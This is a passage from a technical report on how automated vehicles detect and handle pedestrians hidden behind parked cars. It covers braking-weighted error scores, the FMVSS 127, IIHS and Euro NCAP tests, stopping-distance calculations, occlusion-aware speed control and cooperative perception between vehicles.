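Popov and colleagues say that matching the average German driver would require fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours. If a car meets, for illustration, 100 hazards an hour, fewer than one in ten million can end in an accident. A miss rate of 3% or 27% per image cannot be compared directly with that target. Their model also treats accidents below 54 km/h as minor. That may be reasonable for people inside cars, but a pedestrian can easily die at that speed, so the model would need changes before it could cover pedestrians.

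### Weighting errors by the braking they would demand

Ordinary detection scores give the same penalty for missing a parked car 50 m away in another lane as for missing a car 10 m straight ahead. Kaul and colleagues instead score each miss by the hardest braking it would have required at any moment before the system found the object. For a stationary object directly ahead, the calculation is:

required braking = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

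Here v is the vehicle's speed, R is the distance to the object and t is the system's reaction time, which the researchers set at 0.3 seconds. At 30 mph, or 13.4 m/s, the formula gives these results:

| Distance to the missed object | Required braking | Category used by Kaul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.5 m/s² | moderate |
| 25 m | 4.3 m/s² | critical |
| 15 m | 8.2 m/s² | imminent |
| 10 m | 15 m/s², more than a car can manage | imminent |

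A false positive can be scored by the speed the vehicle would lose if it braked for the phantom object. The score grows with braking time, so gentle braking over 12 seconds can count for more than hard braking over 1.5 seconds.

The researchers tested three systems on cars and trucks in two driving datasets, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. For cars in the nuScenes dataset, BEVFusion's phantom detections would have caused less than a tenth of the speed loss caused by those of AB3DMOT, a system that uses only lidar. But BEVFusion had more critical misses, with 919 compared with 696 for AB3DMOT. Part of this difference in misses may come from the confidence threshold, because the researchers used the same one for all three systems even though the systems' confidence scores are not directly comparable.

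The counts of critical errors are probably much too high. The method checks whether a collision is physically possible but ignores lanes, so it counts oncoming cars on the other side of the road. About 90% of the nuScenes cars counted as critical misses were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find failures that deserve a closer look, not to certify a system as safe.

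They did not test pedestrians or sort errors by occlusion, but the same weighting could be added to the risk sum. On the 90/10 street, visible and hidden pedestrians each account for half of the misses. Suppose a miss is five times as likely to require critical braking when the pedestrian is largely hidden, because the detector tends to find hidden pedestrians later and closer to the car. Hidden pedestrians would then account for five-sixths of the critical misses, although they make up a tenth of the people on the street.

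### What standards and track tests require

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design is not good enough. For example, a detector may miss a half-hidden child even though no part has failed. To follow the standard, manufacturers must look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard describes a process, so it does not prescribe a particular occluder, speed or miss rate.

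US law is more specific. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) sets performance requirements for automatic emergency braking in cars and light trucks of up to about 4.5 tonnes. Its purpose, according to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, is to reduce deaths and injuries in crashes where drivers brake too little or not at all. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph. To pass the track tests, a vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian dummy, which in one test crosses from behind an obstruction. NHTSA corrected an error in that scenario in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

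The rule has not yet taken full effect. NHTSA adopted it in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. An industry group challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. On 24 November 2026, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. Despite the title, the extension is not final, and the public has 60 days to comment.

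NHTSA says preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speeds and in low light, but it gives no results for obstructed pedestrians. It is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposed delay to automatic emergency braking in new cars unnecessary and said it puts road users in further danger (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026).

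Two rating programmes also include a hidden child. Neither is legally binding, but manufacturers want good ratings. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tests cars with a child dummy that runs into the road from behind parked vehicles. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, the car approaches at 12 and 25 mph in daylight. The two tests in the dark use an adult dummy and no parked vehicles, so a car can earn a top rating without being tested on a hidden pedestrian at night. In Europe, Euro NCAP's *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019) includes a child who runs out from behind an obstruction and would be hit by the middle of the car's front if the car did not brake. Euro NCAP has since revised its protocols.

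| Standard or programme | Type | Obstructed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | design and testing process | no set test |
| FMVSS 127 | US law, with a deadline of 2029 that may move to 2031 | pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction |
| IIHS | US rating | child runs out from behind parked vehicles at 12 and 25 mph |
| Euro NCAP, 2019 version | European rating | child runs out from behind an obstruction |

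The tests vary features such as the car's speed, the lighting and whether the pedestrian is an adult or a child, but none appears to vary the size of the occluder in steps.

### What one fixed layout leaves untested

A simple calculation shows why the occluder's size matters even if the detector is perfect. Suppose a child runs out from in front of a parked vehicle that hides them completely, on a course to meet the middle of an approaching car. The child is in view before the collision for:

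time in view = c/u + g/v

Here c is the sideways distance from the car's centre line to the near side of the parked vehicle, g is the gap along the road between the parked vehicle and the child's path, u is the child's speed, and v is the car's speed. The formula treats the child as a point and places the camera at the front of the car.

A van that is 0.3 m wider than a car and parked against the same kerb reduces c by 0.3 m. The table uses a gap g of 1 m, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds for the moving car, and the dry-road braking rate in the NIST formula. Under these assumptions, the moving car needs 12 m to stop from 25 mph.

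| Parked vehicle | Child's speed | Distance at which the child appears, at 25 mph | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, c = 2.0 m | 5 km/h | 17.1 m | 39 mph |
| Van, c = 1.7 m | 5 km/h | 14.7 m | 32 mph |
| Car, c = 2.0 m | 11 km/h | 8.5 m | 16 mph |
| Van, c = 1.7 m | 11 km/h | 7.3 m | 14 mph |

A system that passes at 25 mph with the slower child cannot stop for the faster one at that speed, whichever vehicle is parked there. The extra width of the van lowers the highest safe speed by 2 mph for the faster child and by 7 mph for the slower one. The parked vehicle's length makes no difference as long as it hides the child until they run out.

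Late recognition has the same effect as a wider occluder. A child moving at 11 km/h, or about 3 m/s, covers 0.3 m in a tenth of a second. If a detector needs an extra tenth of a second to recognise the child behind the car, the highest safe speed drops from 16 to 14 mph, just as it does with the van.

The occluder's height affects what a test measures. A child emerging from behind a tall van goes from fully hidden to fully visible very quickly, so the test mainly measures how fast the car reacts. Behind a low bonnet, the child's head may show much earlier, which gives a detector more time if it can recognise a head alone. A test with a single layout cannot distinguish poor recognition from slow braking. It also leaves out occluders such as hedges, poles and other people, and pedestrians who stand half hidden for several seconds before they move.

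### Detecting that a pedestrian is partly hidden

A vehicle could be more careful around a pedestrian if it knew that part of them was hidden. Onyenweaku and colleagues found a way to detect this by comparing two estimates of how far away the pedestrian is, both from the same camera.

1. The first estimate comes from the height of the detector's box. Because the box usually covers the whole person, this estimate hardly changes when an occluder hides their legs.
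2. The second comes from a network that estimates the distance of every pixel. The method takes the nearest surface inside the box, which is usually the occluder if there is one.
3. If the second distance is much shorter than the first, the pedestrian is probably behind something.

For one visible pedestrian, the two estimates were 10.5 m and 10.7 m. For an occluded one, they were 20.8 m and 13.6 m.

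The method ranked heavily occluded pedestrians as more likely to be hidden than visible ones 91% of the time, but the figure was only 78% for partly occluded pedestrians. Guessing would score 50%. For partly occluded pedestrians within 20 m, where a warning would be most urgent, the figure was about 73%. The method needs no training on occlusion labels, and the comparison takes about 0.3 milliseconds on a laptop, though the network that estimates depth takes much longer.

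The warning works only if the detector has already drawn a box around the pedestrian, so it cannot help with the 27% of largely hidden pedestrians that the detector misses. A box that covers only the visible part exaggerates the disagreement, but the method would still flag the pedestrian as hidden.

### Slowing down near blind spots

When a pedestrian is hidden from every sensor, a vehicle can only slow down or move to a position with a better view. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that assumes there may be a road user in every hidden area near the route. The method estimates where that hypothetical road user could go in the next few seconds and lowers the vehicle's speed limit as the risk rises, but never to zero, so the vehicle keeps moving.

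The simulation compared a vehicle using the method with one that ignored blind spots and one that planned for the worst case. Each vehicle drove through five scenarios 500 times.

| Scenario | Collisions when ignoring blind spots | Collisions with the speed limit | Extra travel time with the speed limit | Worst-case runs that froze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 6.0% | 45% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 12% | 0.6% |
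| 3 | 8.6% | 1.4% | 48% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 57% | 0% |
| 5 | 24.0% | 10.0% | 10% | 97.8% |

Slowing down reduced collisions in every scenario, by a factor of 2.4 to 6. The worst-case vehicle never collided, but in two scenarios it usually stopped and did not move again. A vehicle that blocks the road in 98% of runs is not usable.

These collision rates are far higher than a real vehicle's would be, because every scenario contained a hidden road user who moved into the vehicle's path. Most real blind spots are empty, so the vehicle would lose time at all of them but rarely prevent a crash. The time lost per crash prevented depends on how often someone is hidden in one. In road tests, the vehicle using the method also slowed down earlier than expert drivers did.

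*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that lets the designer choose how much risk to accept. It estimates the probability of passing a blind spot without a collision and slows the vehicle when this probability falls below the chosen target, such as 95%. The researchers tested it in a simulator with pedestrians walking out from behind a parked truck.

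| Start distance and speed | Safety target | Safe runs and average time with the controller | Safe runs and average time with worst-case braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m, 2 m/s | 90% | 98%, 26.9 s | 100%, 55.5 s |
| 120 m, 6 m/s | 95% | 98%, 23.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s |
| 60 m, 2 m/s | 90% | 100%, 11.2 s | 98%, 22.6 s |

Worst-case braking took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long without a clear gain in safety, but each figure comes from only 50 runs. Even if all 50 are safe, the true collision rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. That rate would be unacceptable for a vehicle that passes parked trucks many times a day.

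The controller also calculated risk using the same pattern of pedestrian arrivals that the researchers used to test it, an advantage a real vehicle would lack. On a real street, a manufacturer would have to estimate how often people step out, and that rate may be very different outside a school at drop-off time, as in the Santa Monica crash, than at midnight. If the estimate is too low, the vehicle will drive too fast even though its calculated risk meets the target.

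Vehicles could reduce needless braking by working out which blind spots matter. Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026) argue in *What's Hidden Matters* that treating all blind spots alike makes a vehicle too defensive. They ranked hidden road users in nuScenes by how much the vehicle's planned route would change if it knew about them. A truck about to pull out from behind a parked flatbed ranks high, while a parked car behind a wall would rank low.

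They then used 1,250 high-ranking scenes to train and test vision-language models on describing the hidden road user and where the danger lay. Without extra training, the best of 18 models picked the correct one of eight directions only 38% of the time. Extra training improved the answers considerably. Choosing scenes by their effect on the route worked about 30% better than choosing them at random.

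These results are not enough to validate a safety function. GPT-5 wrote the reference answers after the researchers gave it the hidden road user's type and position, so the scores measure agreement with another model's description. The test scenes were also chosen because they contained an important hidden road user, so the results do not show how often a model would raise a false alarm when a blind spot is empty.

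### Sharing views between vehicles

A pedestrian hidden from one vehicle is often visible to another, which could send a warning by radio. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded traffic from urban roads and intersections to estimate how much such warnings would reduce risk.

Their risk score rises when two road users are close together and moving quickly relative to each other while one cannot see the other. It accumulates for as long as the view is blocked, so a long period of mild danger can count as much as a brief severe one. A score of 100 milliseconds is equivalent to 100 milliseconds at maximum risk, and the researchers call anything above 200 milliseconds high risk.

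They found that sharing brings a large benefit only when 75% to 90% of vehicles are connected. If a warning needs one connected vehicle to send it and another to receive it, and a share q of vehicles is connected, the chance that both are connected is q², which helps explain why the share must be so high.

| Vehicles connected | Chance that a given pair can communicate |
|---|---|
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 25% |
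| 75% | 56% |
| 90% | 81% |

Several vehicles may see the same pedestrian, which improves the odds that at least one can send a warning. But only connected vehicles can receive it, so if 25% of vehicles are connected, the other 75% get no warning.

The researchers therefore proposed that connected vehicles should also warn unconnected ones. With 25% of vehicles connected, this scheme reduced risk more than ordinary sharing did with 75% connected. Connecting more than 50% brought little further benefit. The scheme would make shared perception useful years earlier, but drivers of unconnected vehicles would need a device to receive the warnings and enough time to react.

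The estimated benefits are probably upper limits. The researchers assume that a road user who is aware of another can avoid a collision, so the risk score falls to zero as soon as either becomes aware of the other. The finding that full connection eliminates the risk follows from this assumption. A real warning may arrive late, give the wrong position for the pedestrian or report someone who isn't there. A child who appears 8.5 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph is three-quarters of a second away, so even a short delay could remove much of the benefit. The sending vehicle's detector also has its own error curve, and it may miss the pedestrian if they are half hidden from that side too.

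### What a safety claim about occlusion would need

A manufacturer that says its system copes with occlusion could support the claim with the following tests and figures.

1. **Occluder size.** Track tests should change the occluder's width and height one at a time, and repeat the most difficult layouts in the dark and with faster pedestrians. The report should give the occluder's dimensions and all distances, along with the share of the pedestrian hidden in each frame.
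2. **Error curve.** The report should give miss rates at ten or so levels of occlusion, including those above 80%. Each rate needs the number of separate encounters behind it, the confidence threshold and the number of false positives.
3. **Consecutive misses.** For each encounter, the report should state how long the system took to recognise the pedestrian after they first came into view, whether it lost them again, and whether the car still had room to stop.
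4. **Outcome.** Impact speed is more informative than a pass or fail, because hitting a child at 5 mph and at 25 mph are both failures but have very different consequences.
5. **Needless braking.** The same occluders should appear in runs with nobody behind them. A vehicle that brakes hard at every parked van would do well in the other tests but could cause rear-end collisions on the road.
6. **Exposure.** To turn the error curve into a risk estimate, the manufacturer needs to measure how often each level of occlusion occurs in the areas and at the times of day when the vehicle will operate.

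Stronger safety claims need more tests. If a system misses nothing in 300 separate encounters, that supports a miss rate below about 1%. Showing this at each of ten levels of occlusion would take 3,000 encounters, and thousands of frames from the same few encounters would not be a substitute. Track tests on that scale would be expensive, so most of the tests would probably have to be simulated, with enough real ones to check that the simulated detector fails under the same conditions as the real one.

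Road driving alone cannot fill the gap before a system is released. By the same rule, showing an accident rate below one in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 accident-free hours. Popov and colleagues consider it impractical to gather enough evidence this way. A serious weakness could also go undetected, because a fleet might spend most of those hours on roads where people rarely step out from behind parked vans.
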